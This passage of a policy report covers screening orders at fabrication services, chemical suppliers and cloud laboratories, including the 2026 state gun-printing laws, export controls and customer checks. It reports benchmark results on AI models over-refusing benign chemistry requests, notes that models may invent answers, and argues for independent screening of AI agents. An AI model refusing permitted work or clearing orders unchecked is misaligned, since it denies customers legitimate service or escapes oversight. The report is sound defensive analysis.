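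Michael Weinberg, who oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, disagrees that the technology is ready. Weinberg (2026) argues that even expensive engineering software can't tell whether a spring belongs in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult, and that a gun's safety switch looks much like a door switch. Boston University's *Should It Be That Easy to 3D Print a Gun and Silencer?* describes a related problem at a university that lets students use printers, where a whole weapon taking shape is easy to notice but one small piece of it is much harder to recognise.

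Weinberg and the Columbia researchers are largely discussing different tasks. The Columbia tests showed that software can recognise a known device, but they didn't cover working out what a part does, which is the subject of Weinberg's strongest examples. A service can reasonably use a detector for catalogued firearm parts, but it shouldn't treat the lack of a match as evidence that an unfamiliar part is harmless.

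### The 2026 laws in New York, California and Washington

New York and California now have laws covering fabrication machines, and Washington has one covering the people who use them. None of these laws requires a fabrication service to check its customers' files with detection software.

On May 27, 2026, New York's governor signed a budget bill containing the state's rules for three-dimensional printers, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines these printers to include machines that build or cut an object from a digital file, so the rules cover CNC mills. A companion section, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), prohibits anyone from selling or delivering one of these machines in the state unless it has technology that checks every file and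 refuses those that would produce a firearm or illegal firearm parts.

This ban has not started. State agencies have 90 days to convene a working group of experts, which then has a year to recommend standards. The state has another nine months to issue rules, and the ban begins a year later. If every stage takes the full time, the ban will begin around the middle of 2029. If the working group finds that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group decides that it is.

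The ban applies to whoever sells or delivers the machine, so it would bind a fabrication service only if the service sold one, such as an old mill. The same budget creates crimes that cover the service's ordinary work. Barros Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the budget makes it a felony to manufacture, or cause someone else to manufacture, a ghost gun (a gun without a serial number), an unfinished frame or receiver, a silencer or a "major component of a firearm".

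California's governor signed AB 2047 on September 26 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The bill uses the Civil Code's definition of a printer (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), which covers only machines that build objects up in layers and so excludes CNC mills.

The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), relies on ASTM International, a private standards body. From July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to publish its own requirements. A year after that, the state will ban the sale of printers that don't meet them. Even if ASTM publishes in time for the first check, the ban might not begin until the middle of 2030. If ASTM hasn't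 published a standard by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never begin.

Earlier drafts were more demanding. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) analyses the June version, which would have allowed sales only of printer models on a state list. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that later amendments removed the list, the detailed requirements for detection software and a $25,000 penalty. But they also removed an exemption for industrial printers, so a 3D-printing bureau's next machine could need detection software. Morales's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026) reports that machines already in use are exempt.

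Washington considered a blocking requirement too, but BillTrack50 (2026) lists that bill as dead on March 12. The governor signed a different bill, HB 2320, on March 24, according to Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026), and nearly all of it took effect immediately.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026) applies directly to fabrication services. It bars anyone without a federal licence from knowingly or recklessly making a frame or receiver, finished or unfinished, by printer, CNC mill "or by other means". A first violation carries a $500 penalty, and repeated violations are crimes. Making a part meant solely for converting a weapon into a machine gun is a felony, with narrow exceptions such as licensed work for the armed forces or the police. A court might well consider the operator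 of an automated service reckless if it knows that customers sometimes upload gun parts and makes no attempt to detect them.

| | New York | California, AB 2047 | Washington, HB 2320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers and cutting machines such as CNC mills | 3D printers only | Any means of manufacture |
| Main duty | Sell only machines that block gun files; separate crimes for making gun parts | Sell only printers that block gun files | Do not make certain parts or pass on gun files without a federal licence |
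| Start of duty | One year after the state issues rules, probably 2029 or later | One year after state requirements, if ASTM publishes a standard | March 24, 2026 |
| Does it bind a fabrication service? | The crimes do; the blocking rule does only if it sells a machine | Only if it sells a printer | Yes |

Washington also prohibits transferring a design file for a firearm, or for an unfinished frame or receiver, to anyone who lacks the right federal licence. A platform that automatically offers jobs to its partners could break this rule by sending the file to an unlicensed shop, even if the shop turns the job down. As with export-controlled drawings, the platform has to run its check before it sends the file.

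These restrictions complicate library matching, because a detection company can't safely give its collection of gun files to every machine shop. New York authorises a state library but limits access to groups such as printer manufacturers, software vendors with relevant expertise and public safety experts. In California, people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology are protected from civil liability under one of the state's laws. Washington's rules on transferring files have no obvious equivalent. A vendor could instead distribute geometric signatures, which would presumably be much harder to turn back into a printable part, or keep the library on its own server and let services query it.

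### The licence to make firearms for others

Federal law requires anyone in the business of making firearms for sale or distribution to hold a manufacturer's licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The law counts a frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm, so a shop may need the licence even if it never makes a whole gun. Individuals can generally make a gun for their own use without a federal licence, but a company that makes guns for paying customers can't rely on that.

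A part may still legally count as a weapon if the manufacturer leaves the last cuts to the customer. Barros Farrar describes a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an ATF rule on gun-building kits. The Court reasoned that the word "weapon" can describe an unfinished object when its intended function is clear.

States add their own requirements. According to the 2023 Californian law in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), existing law requires a state licence to make more than three firearms a year and bans 3D-printing even one without that licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1263* (2025) states that existing law also bans unlicensed manufacture with CNC mills. These rules already apply to fabrication services in California, regardless of what ASTM decides.

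Firearm parts are easier to write rules for than most dual-use goods. If a file matches a frame or receiver and the service has no manufacturer's licence, it should refuse the order, even if the customer is reputable. If the service is licensed, it must still check whether the customer may receive the part. New York's term "major components" covers more than frames and receivers, so a platform must also determine which state's law applies to a shop before assigning it the job.

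### Arguments about blocking

Supporters' main argument is that 3D printers let people avoid background checks. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) reports that the number of privately made guns that turned up in crimes and were reported to federal authorities rose from roughly 1,600 in 2017 to almost 27,500 in 2023. The federal report behind those figures didn't separate 3D-printed guns from others, such as those built from kits. According to Columbia's figures, which count 3D-printed firearms specifically, New York City police seized about 100 in 2019 and more than 600 in 2022.

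Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, argues that 3D printing and digital blueprints have made illegal weapons easier to produce than ever. Its *Leading the Way* cites a seizure of 27 finished or nearly finished guns and two printers from an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. Its *Printing Violence* calls on schools, libraries and community workshops to restrict what their printers can make. Blocking wouldn't have to stop everyone to be useful, and Barros Farrar notes that its supporters are counting on the extra effort to discourage most would-be gunmakers.

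Many people in the industry doubt that it will work. The Association of 3D Printing supports the New York and Californian legislation, yet its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it a political statement. But Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops geometric search software and could profit if the law required it, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use.

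The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also argues that the technology can't do what New York expects of it. Rory Mir of the foundation told Lieb that more aggressive software would block more harmless objects, such as pipes that resemble gun parts, and that sending files to an outside AI service would put private and proprietary designs at risk. Barros Farrar describes another fear, that a system for blocking guns could later block protest symbols or spare parts that manufacturers don't want copied.

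Gun-rights groups object on constitutional grounds. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, says Washington's restrictions on files raise issues under the First, Second and Fifth Amendments. The Supreme Court's decision on gun kits didn't settle whether a gun file is protected speech.

Several of these objections apply less to a fabrication service than to a printer at home. Weinberg points out that home printers lack the processing power for detailed analysis and often have no internet connection. A service already analyses every file on its own servers to set a price, and its customers can't alter the software on its machines. The file also isn't private from the service, because the customer sent it there for manufacture. Customers still have a legitimate interest in how their files are handled, so a service should tell them if it sends files to an outside detector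 or keeps them longer for screening.

Blocking ordinary parts is also less serious when a person can correct the mistake. A printer that mistakes a pipe for a weapon part refuses to print it. A service can hold the order, ask the customer what the pipe is for and release the order the same day, although this works only if it doesn't hold too many orders.

### What platforms publish

Platforms' published policies differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns* reports that Thingiverse, a site where people share 3D-printing files, bans functional firearms, critical gun parts and accessories that make a weapon more lethal, but allows costume props, airsoft models and toy replicas. Printago, a 3D-printing platform, says it will not voluntarily scan files or monitor prints, partly because it expects screening to flag too many harmless items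 and miss too many weapon parts.

Thingiverse's policy is sensible, but software can't enforce it from shape alone. A film prop may look more like a gun than most real gun components, so a detector may flag the prop and pass the component. The material, the dimensions and the customer's business would help a reviewer tell them apart. California's law similarly exempts printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry.

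Thingiverse only hosts files, so it loses little by removing one. A fabrication service may have accepted payment and promised a delivery date before it notices a problem. Its terms should list the parts it won't make, explain when it will ask for a licence, and reserve the right to pause an order without charge while it asks. Printago rejects file scanning. A service that does the same can still check licences and the circumstances of the order, but it would have to rely on its staff to recognise the part.

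### What an order contains besides a shape

An item's export classification, its entry on a control list, usually depends on more than its shape. Machining orders are easier to classify because they often include a drawing as well as a 3D model. The drawing may give the alloy, tolerances and surface finish, which help because some control-list entries depend on material or precision. Its title block may also name the designer or the larger assembly. An export notice in the margin, as in the Quicksilver case, is a direct warning.

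3D-printing orders often contain less information. The common STL format describes only an object's surface, as *C3PO* explains, and the customer typically picks the material from a menu. A printing bureau that receives only an STL file has no title block to read, so it should use its order form to ask about export controls.

An order for a bare circuit board reveals even less about what the board is for. The files show copper tracks, holes and layers, and much the same board could go into a washing machine or a guided weapon. A manufacturer that also fits the components receives a parts list, which is far more useful because some chips and sensors have their own control-list entries. By contrast, a short stretch of DNA sequence can identify a virus.

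A language model could read the drawing, the notes, the parts list and the customer's emails together. There seems to be very little published research on how accurately models assign export classifications, so a service that wants to use one will have to test it. The service could collect several hundred parts that BIS or experienced specialists have already classified, have the model classify them without seeing the answers, and compare the results.

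Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure. If 2% of a shop's parts are controlled, a model that labels every part "EAR99", the residual class for unlisted goods, will be right 98% of the time and miss every controlled part. The service should count those misses separately from overcautious classifications, because a miss can lead the shop to send a drawing abroad illegally, while an overcautious classification only delays it.

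Even a good model can't recover a fact missing from the files, such as what the designer intended the part to do, and it may invent a plausible answer instead. It would be safer to let the model hold a file or draft a question for the customer, but not clear a drawing for transfer abroad by itself. The service could relax that rule for types of part on which the model has a long record of agreeing with specialists.

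### A thousand false alarms for ten hits

Suppose a service receives 100,000 orders and ten of them are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful orders and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It will flag about ten harmful orders and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged order in a hundred is harmful, much as in the earlier Xometry example.

In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate orders that it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged order is harmful is

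*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When harmful orders are this rare, improving *s* hardly helps. Raising it from 99% to 100% catches one more harmful order per million orders. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01%, the Columbia researchers' target, reduces false alarms from 1,000 to ten per 100,000 orders.

Checking all 100,000 files with the geometric signature would take about three hours, at 107 milliseconds each. Human review would take much longer. If clearing a false alarm takes 15 minutes, clearing 1,000 would take one person 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

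A second check can remove most of that work if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table uses the same 100,000 orders to compare several ways of adding a second check.

| Screen | Harmful orders caught | False alarms | Harmful share of flagged orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 102 |
| Two equally good, independent checks; flag only if both object | 9.8 | 10 | About 1 in 2 |
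| A weaker independent second check, which catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%; flag only if both object | 8.9 | 50 | About 1 in 7 |
| Two equally good checks, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms; flag only if both object | 9.8 | 500 | About 1 in 52 |
| Two equally good, independent checks; flag if either objects | 10.0 | 1,990 | About 1 in 200 |

Two detectors that both judge shape are unlikely to be independent. If one mistakes a pipe for a barrel, the other may well do the same, particularly if both were trained on the same library. A check on the customer's licence or line of business uses different evidence, so its mistakes are more likely to fall on different orders. It doesn't have to be very accurate to help, as the third row shows, although the weaker check in that row also releases about one of the ten harmful orders.

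Requiring both the file check and the customer check to flag an order suits doubtful matches, because the service would otherwise have too many orders to review. It would be a bad rule for parts that are illegal to make without a licence. If the file clearly matches a machine-gun conversion device, the service shouldn't release the order just because the customer has a respectable record.

The calculation also depends on each design file showing what makes the order harmful. If only four of the ten harmful orders are for catalogued weapon parts and the other six are for ordinary brackets meant for harmful use, the detector will catch about four, plus any bracket it flags by mistake. It will still raise about 1,000 false alarms, and better shape-matching won't find the other six orders.

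## How should orders for chemicals and remote laboratory work be screened?

A custom chemical is easier to check than a bracket, because the customer has to specify the molecule and governments publish lists of dangerous ones. Remote laboratory work is harder to check. The customer orders a series of operations, such as mixing, heating and measuring, and may want only the data back, so there may be no product to look up.

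### What the control lists cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains chemical warfare agents and some of the chemicals used to make them.
- Schedule 2 contains other toxic chemicals and precursors. According to *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, agencies worldwide tightly regulate their purchase.
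- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that could also go into weapons but that industry makes in large quantities for legitimate purposes. The controls on them are looser.

*Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (2021) describes the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 as dual-use, so a match with either schedule is a reason to check the customer, but not necessarily to refuse the order.

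The Australia Group, an informal export-control arrangement, keeps its own lists. Its 43 participants agree to require export licences for certain chemical precursors, pathogens and toxins, and for some laboratory and factory equipment, including chemical-plant valves. A supplier needs to check the convention's lists as well as these, because the convention also restricts what people may make and hold.

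Some entries name a single substance, which a supplier can usually match by its Chemical Abstracts Service registry number. Other entries describe a family of molecules that share a core structure and vary within stated limits. One family can have an enormous number of members, many of which nobody has ever made, so no list of names or numbers could cover them all. Software has to check whether the molecule's structure fits the description.

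ChemCrow, a 2024 research system that connected a language model to chemistry software, had a simple version of this check. According to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the system compared any molecule a user asked to synthesize with the three schedules and the Australia Group's list of precursors. If it found a match, it stopped. Otherwise, it calculated how closely the molecule resembled the nearest listed one and gave a warning if the resemblance passed a threshold. Measuring resemblance is a reasonable way to decide when a chemist should review a request, but it can't determine whether a molecule is dangerous, because similar molecules can have very different effects and a harmful one may not resemble anything on the list.

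A service with a fixed catalogue can do much of this screening in advance. Tyrin and colleagues describe a catalogue of 3.4 billion molecules. If each check took a millisecond, one processor could check them all in about 39 days, and a hundred processors could do it in less than ten hours. The service could then remove the clear matches and mark the doubtful ones for a chemist to examine if anyone orders them.

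### Can a language model fill the gaps in a list?

A language model might recognise a dangerous compound that nobody has listed. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested this at the same company by asking 11 models how to make 282 compounds. Fifty were benign, and the rest were chemical weapons, explosives, poisons, controlled drugs or substances banned in sport.

Counting refusals alone would have rewarded a model that refused everything, so the researchers used the score

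*A* = √(*cq*),

where *c* is the share of benign requests that the model answered and *q* is its average refusal rate across the other five categories. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost every controlled compound, but it also refused about 95% of the benign ones, so it scored only about 23%. Another model answered nearly everything and scored close to zero.

The best models scored about 85%, but some did worse on a second set of 201 designer drugs, most of them chemical relatives of controlled substances. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from about 85% to 67%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell only from about 84% to 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised which substances are controlled without learning what makes them harmful. Such a model would add little to a list check, because it would fail on the same unfamiliar compounds.

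The models' answers also depended on how the request identified the molecule. A service should therefore convert every order to one standard representation and run the list check on the structure itself, regardless of the model's answer.

The score counts refusal as the right answer for every compound outside the benign group. This makes sense for a public chatbot but less sense for a chemical supplier. A drug company may hold a licence to study a controlled substance, and many substances banned in sport are ordinary medicines. A supplier would usually want the model to hold the order while someone checks the licence.

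### What suppliers ask about end use

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to obtain an end-use certificate before exporting a Schedule 3 chemical to one of the few countries outside the treaty. In the certificate, the receiving state promises that nobody will use the chemical for a prohibited purpose or transfer it again, and states the type and quantity, the end use, and the name and address of each end user.

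A supplier could ask most of the same questions about any doubtful order, but the answers are more useful when it can compare them with other records. Sandia National Laboratories' *TESI User Guide v2* (2024) describes a standalone tool that links a chemical company's product, customer, sales and shipping databases so that staff can spot abnormalities, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's usual purchases or a delivery address that doesn't match the business. The tool estimates the relative risk of the sale, and the company then decides what to do under its own policies.

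These comparisons work best for chemicals with a sales history. A supplier of a common solvent knows which industries buy it and roughly how much they need, but a custom molecule may never have had a buyer. The supplier can still ask whether the quantity fits the stated experiment. A few milligrams may be enough for a first laboratory test, so a request for kilograms of an untested compound needs an explanation.

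Drug developers often keep their projects secret, so a supplier that demands the full research plan will lose honest customers. It could instead ask for the order's general purpose, the work site and the name of someone responsible for chemical safety there. It needs more detail only if the compound or the customer is already a concern.

### How a cloud laboratory takes an order

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments customers submit remotely. Unlike an ordinary contract research company, it lets customers specify the experiment themselves (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). Its staff may therefore know how to run every step without knowing what the customer is trying to achieve.

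Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud labs and other new actors in the biotechnology ecosystem*, describe the process. The authors study arms and dual-use trade controls at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Suppose a French dairy company wants an American cloud laboratory to find out how long a cheese-making enzyme stays active at different temperatures:

1. The company creates a profile with its contact details, affiliation and payment information. It designs the experiment in the laboratory's software, which converts the design into instructions for the machines. It may post a sample of the enzyme or use materials the laboratory stocks.
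2. The machines run the experiment. The company can often watch the data arrive almost immediately and change the instructions, perhaps by adding a higher temperature.
3. The laboratory sends a report or makes the data available to download. Sometimes it also ships back a physical product.

A check at submission doesn't cover later changes to the experiment, so the laboratory should check each change before running it. If software chooses the next experiment from the last result, waiting for a person to approve each one would defeat the purpose of automation. A reviewer could instead approve a range in advance, such as a particular enzyme at any temperature between 4 and 60 degrees, and the system would pause if the software chose an experiment outside it.

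### Export controls at each stage

The dairy company's order probably needs no export licence. A similar order for a listed toxin with medical uses could need a licence at several points. The table shows how Brockmann and colleagues apply the Australia Group's lists, mainly as the European Union implements them.

| Stage | What may cross a border | When controls may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting | Samples | The material is on a list, or a catch-all control applies |
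| Contracting | Experimental instructions | They contain information required to develop a weapon, which is possible but unlikely |
| Contracting | Access to the laboratory's software | The software is controlled and the country treats online access as an export |
| Experiment | Interim data and new instructions | They count as controlled technical data |
| Experiment | Advice from the laboratory's staff | It may count as technical assistance |
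| Return | Final data and analysis | They count as controlled technical data, unless an exemption applies |
| Return | Products or leftover samples | The material is on a list, or a catch-all control applies |

Physical materials are the easiest to deal with because either party can look them up and customs officers can inspect the parcel. Data are much harder because most of what a cloud laboratory produces is early-stage research, which could fall under the exemption for basic scientific research. The parties also have to decide whether the information is "required" for a controlled purpose, and governments interpret that term differently.

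Cloud laboratories usually keep their software on their own servers and let customers use it through a website. Countries may also disagree about whether this counts as exporting the software, so a laboratory with customers in several countries can't assume that the same rule applies in all of them.

Controls on technical assistance don't readily fit a service that machines perform without human advice. A staff member who helps a customer design the experiment is closer to providing technical assistance in the usual sense. An AI agent that gives the same help presumably poses a similar risk, but Brockmann and colleagues don't settle how the law would classify that help.

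Brockmann and colleagues find few red flags, beyond listed chemicals and pathogens, that could alert a laboratory to a weapons purpose, so catch-all controls may not help much. They also doubt that a laboratory could always verify a customer's claimed affiliation. Checking affiliations would probably hinder a small group more than a government, which could order through a real university.

Automated laboratories record every instruction and result, so investigators can later reconstruct what happened. But many countries require proof of intent for a criminal conviction, and a log of routine operations may not show what the laboratory's managers knew. Brockmann and colleagues recommend that licensing authorities contact laboratories early. This would help the laboratories comply and make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know the rules. American cloud laboratories have reported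 that working with the authorities helped them strengthen their vetting.

A domestic order for work with unlisted materials is not normally an export, so the laboratory needs its own rules for deciding whether to accept it.

### Fifteen organisations and a proposed consortium

In 2025, RAND, an American research institute, published a survey of 15 cloud-laboratory organisations in five countries. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most detailed public survey of the field. The survey records the organisations' scientific disciplines and, where public, the size of their facilities and the number of instruments. According to RAND's *terrorism risk management* page, it also discusses how the technology could help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

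Two of the survey's authors proposed a Cloud Laboratory Security Consortium in 2024, modelled on the IGSC, the DNA suppliers' consortium. Cloud laboratories would adopt shared standards for screening and customer checks, and exchange information about orders. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also cite the concern behind such proposals, which is that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots run it in another.

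Fifteen organisations could agree on rules far more easily than thousands of machine shops could. The consortium could also build on the IGSC, which Brockmann and colleagues report already includes a major cloud laboratory and several biofoundries (automated facilities for engineering biological systems). But joining would be voluntary, which would leave the same gap as in DNA screening. Members in five countries would also have to work out what customer information they could lawfully share.

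### Security tiers for automated laboratories

A single standard for all laboratories could impose pointless checks on one that only measures the purity of medicines. Smith and colleagues propose three tiers of safeguards, with stricter ones for more capable laboratories. To develop the tiers, they reviewed public documents and held 19 interviews with 21 people between September and December 2025. Nine were experts in biosecurity and related fields, seven worked in the biotechnology industry, and five ran or worked in automated laboratories.

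Existing US biosafety rules mostly depend on which organisms a laboratory knowingly handles. Smith and colleagues instead classify a laboratory by its latent capability, meaning the most harmful thing it could produce if an attacker took full control of its systems and safeguards. A laboratory that has only tested cheese enzymes could belong in the highest tier if its equipment could make a dangerous virus.

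| Tier | What the laboratory could do | Customer checks | Order checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-0 | Cannot make, modify or grow organisms, viruses or DNA | Standard practice only | Standard practice only |
| AST-1 | Can do some of this, but has no known ability to make pathogens | Basic identity check, such as confirming an institutional email address | Sequence screening, as DNA suppliers do |
| AST-2 Low | Could make a pathogen or engineer proteins relevant to one | Watchlist and government checks; rigorous verification of the customer | Screening of protocols for dual-use techniques; more advanced sequence screening; sequencing of all incoming materials |
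| AST-2 High | As above, with factors that make misuse more likely or more damaging | Alerts shared with other laboratories; checks on company ownership and the source of payments | Sequencing of all outgoing materials before shipment |

Each tier includes the checks from the tiers below it. Unassessed laboratories that can work with organisms or DNA go into AST-1. In the top tier, a laboratory is more likely to count as High if it accepts customers' samples, ships biological materials, can greatly increase production or could easily carry out dangerous work. Smith and colleagues leave industry and regulators to set the exact thresholds.

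The tiers also cover cybersecurity, insiders and external audits. Stopping a fraudulent customer would achieve little if an intruder could break into the system and submit instructions directly. But for order screening alone, the classification may overstate the risk, because a customer ordering through the normal website has far less control than an attacker who has taken over the laboratory.

Most of the laboratory operators and biosecurity experts interviewed thought that current automated laboratories couldn't produce pathogens without extensive work by people on site. Commercial laboratories mainly run standard, repeatable procedures for drug and biotechnology companies, and setting up a complicated new protocol still takes a lot of human effort. Staff would probably also notice an unfamiliar type of experiment. Smith and colleagues conclude that most facilities probably lack the capacity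 to cause serious harm.

The evidence for this is mostly opinion from a small group, some of whom the researchers found through earlier participants. Nobody has formally tested what the laboratories could make, and some facilities outside the review may be more capable. But the interviewees included people who run the equipment, and their account fits the slow progress of laboratory automation elsewhere. The evidence supports modest checks at most laboratories now, and a new assessment whenever a laboratory adds an important capability.

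The framework covers biological risks, so it can't be used to set the rules for chemistry. A company that makes only small molecules would fall into AST-0, where no extra customer or order checks apply, even if its equipment could make a dangerous chemical. An equivalent scale for chemistry might be based on which types of reaction a laboratory can run, how much it can produce and whether it can handle highly toxic materials. Tyrin and colleagues' service, which offers seven types of reaction, would probably rank below a laboratory that accepts any procedure a customer writes.

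### Whole protocols or single items?

A cloud laboratory can screen each item in an order separately or screen the whole protocol. Item screening checks the chemicals, sequences and organisms against lists. It is cheap, gives a clear result and reveals little about the customer's project, but it won't flag an experiment that uses only ordinary materials for a harmful purpose.

Protocol screening examines what the materials and steps would do together. Unlike a check of individual items, it could reveal that a customer who describes an enzyme test has ordered steps unrelated to enzymes, or that the planned quantity is far too large for a test.

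However, experts in gene synthesis and cloud-laboratory security told Smith and colleagues that most intermediate steps in making a virus look almost the same as standard laboratory work. Many dangerous DNA sequences are distinctive, but growing cells or purifying a sample is routine in thousands of harmless projects. Smith and colleagues therefore conclude that protocol screening can't be the only way to detect misuse.

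Current models may also struggle to work out what a protocol would produce. Wang and colleagues asked models to predict whether reactions run in the company's laboratory had succeeded. A simple statistical baseline beat every model on every type of reaction, except for one model on one type. Recognising danger is a different task, but it also requires some understanding of what a reaction will yield, so it would be unwise to let a model clear an unfamiliar chemical protocol by itself.

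Automated laboratories often check instructions for errors, which people could mistake for screening them for harm. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into molecular biology experiments. The system simulates the instructions before running them, which can catch mistakes such as measuring a sample before it is in the instrument. A harmful experiment with correct instructions could still pass. Turner quotes a *Nature* commentary in which James Zou writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and calls for screening experiments before they run. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, has said that the laboratory would need additional safeguards, including steps that require human authorisation and the ability to pause an experiment.

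*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that an independent AI system screen what another AI agent submits to a cloud laboratory. The screener should be independent because an agent trying to complete an experiment is a poor judge of whether that experiment should go ahead. The paper argues that central screening by software isn't enough, and proposes that human committees review complex protocols in sensitive areas.

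A practical system would run item checks on every order, since they cost little and the law already requires some of them. Protocol checks could then focus on what is new. The laboratory can repeat an approved procedure for the same customer without another full review if the materials are the same and the quantities are similar, but a specialist should look again if the customer changes the organism, the scale or the purpose.

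The specialist also needs to see the customer's earlier orders, because a series of small experiments may make sense only together. Those orders won't reveal work split among several laboratories, because each laboratory could fall into AST-1 and perform a step that looks legitimate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't fully address this problem. They doubt that voluntary cooperation could sustain the necessary data sharing and suggest involving national authorities. That is a good reason to build a reporting channel to government into any consortium from the start.

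### The cost to legitimate research

Reviewing only new protocols would save a lot of work. If a laboratory receives 2,000 protocols a month and a specialist needs an hour for each, reviewing them all would take about a dozen full-time specialists. If 95% repeated approved work, one specialist could review the other 100 in less than a month. The saving would be smaller at a research laboratory whose customers constantly try new methods, and those customers would also face the most delays.

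Delays matter because speed is a large part of what automated services sell. Tyrin and colleagues' fastest order took five business days, so a one-day hold would have made it 20% longer. Waiting for a committee that meets once a month could make the service useless for some projects. Laboratories should have a specialist available every working day and save the committee for cases that raise a policy question.

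Over-refusal could cost even more if a general-purpose model makes the decision. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked models 800 basic questions about molecules, such as how many rings they contained or how much they weighed. Claude Fable 5 refused 38 questions at its lowest reasoning setting and 75, or more than 9%, at its highest. A researcher could get the answer another way, but a customer whose automated project stopped at about one step in ten would probably change suppliers.

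Smith and colleagues argue that security needn't hold back the industry, and point out that many DNA suppliers adopted voluntary screening without harming their growth or profits. The comparison is encouraging, but those suppliers mostly run an automatic check on a DNA sequence. Sequencing every incoming sample and having experts read protocols would cost more, and Smith and colleagues don't estimate how much. They recommend trying the safeguards at volunteer laboratories first. The trial should measure how many suspicious orders the laboratories find, how long honest customers wait, and how many of those customers give up.

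## How should customers be checked, including those that order through AI agents?

The service needs evidence about the customer as well as the order. A design file doesn't show whether a valve body will go to a fertiliser plant, and a protocol doesn't show whether the laboratory that sent it exists. No single check provides all the evidence needed. A company may be properly registered, appear on no watchlist and have an owner with a valid passport, yet still be ordering parts it has no use for.

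### Four questions about a customer

| Question | Useful evidence | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the identity real? | Identity documents, company registration, a reply from contact details the service found itself | Under $2 for a document check, plus staff time to contact the company | What the customer wants |
| Is the customer on a government list? | Name, aliases and address, compared with published lists | The lists are free; each possible match takes staff time | Subsidiaries and front companies that no list names |
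| Who owns it? | Company registers, commercial ownership databases, a signed declaration | Low where registers are open, much higher for private companies elsewhere | Control without ownership |
| Does the order fit its known work? | Earlier orders, line of business, delivery address | Staff time whenever the records don't settle it | A cover story that fits |

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the one-time cost of a document check through a standard identity service at under $2 per user. At that price, checking one person for each of Xometry's 81,821 active buyers would cost less than $164,000. But the check only shows that a person exists and holds the document. The service has to ask the company on the order whether that person works there.

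Suppliers can easily neglect the fourth question because they can't answer it from a list or document. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* mentions that its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to their coworking office without being asked any questions. The address was a reason to ask what work the fragment was for and where it would be done, but not a reason to refuse the order, since many honest start-ups rent desks in such offices.

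### Matching names against a list

Screening programs use fuzzy matching to catch misspelled names that an exact search would miss. The program scores how similar two names are, usually from 0 to 100, and raises an alert when the score is above a chosen threshold. One common measure, edit distance, counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) uses invented names to show how matching customers by counting character edits can go wrong. Changing "ABC International Ltd." to "A&C International LLC", a different company, takes four edits, while changing it to "ABC Int'l Limited", the same company, takes more than ten. A threshold loose enough to match "ABC Int'l Limited" will therefore also flag "A&C International LLC".

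Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, compared fuzzy matching with language models on 2,756 pairs of company names and addresses based on US sanctions lists. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, which matters to a payment network but hardly matters to a manufacturer that screens a new customer once and then spends days making the part. A combined system that sent only the uncertain pairs to a model took 45% less time than using the model for every pair and was just as accurate.

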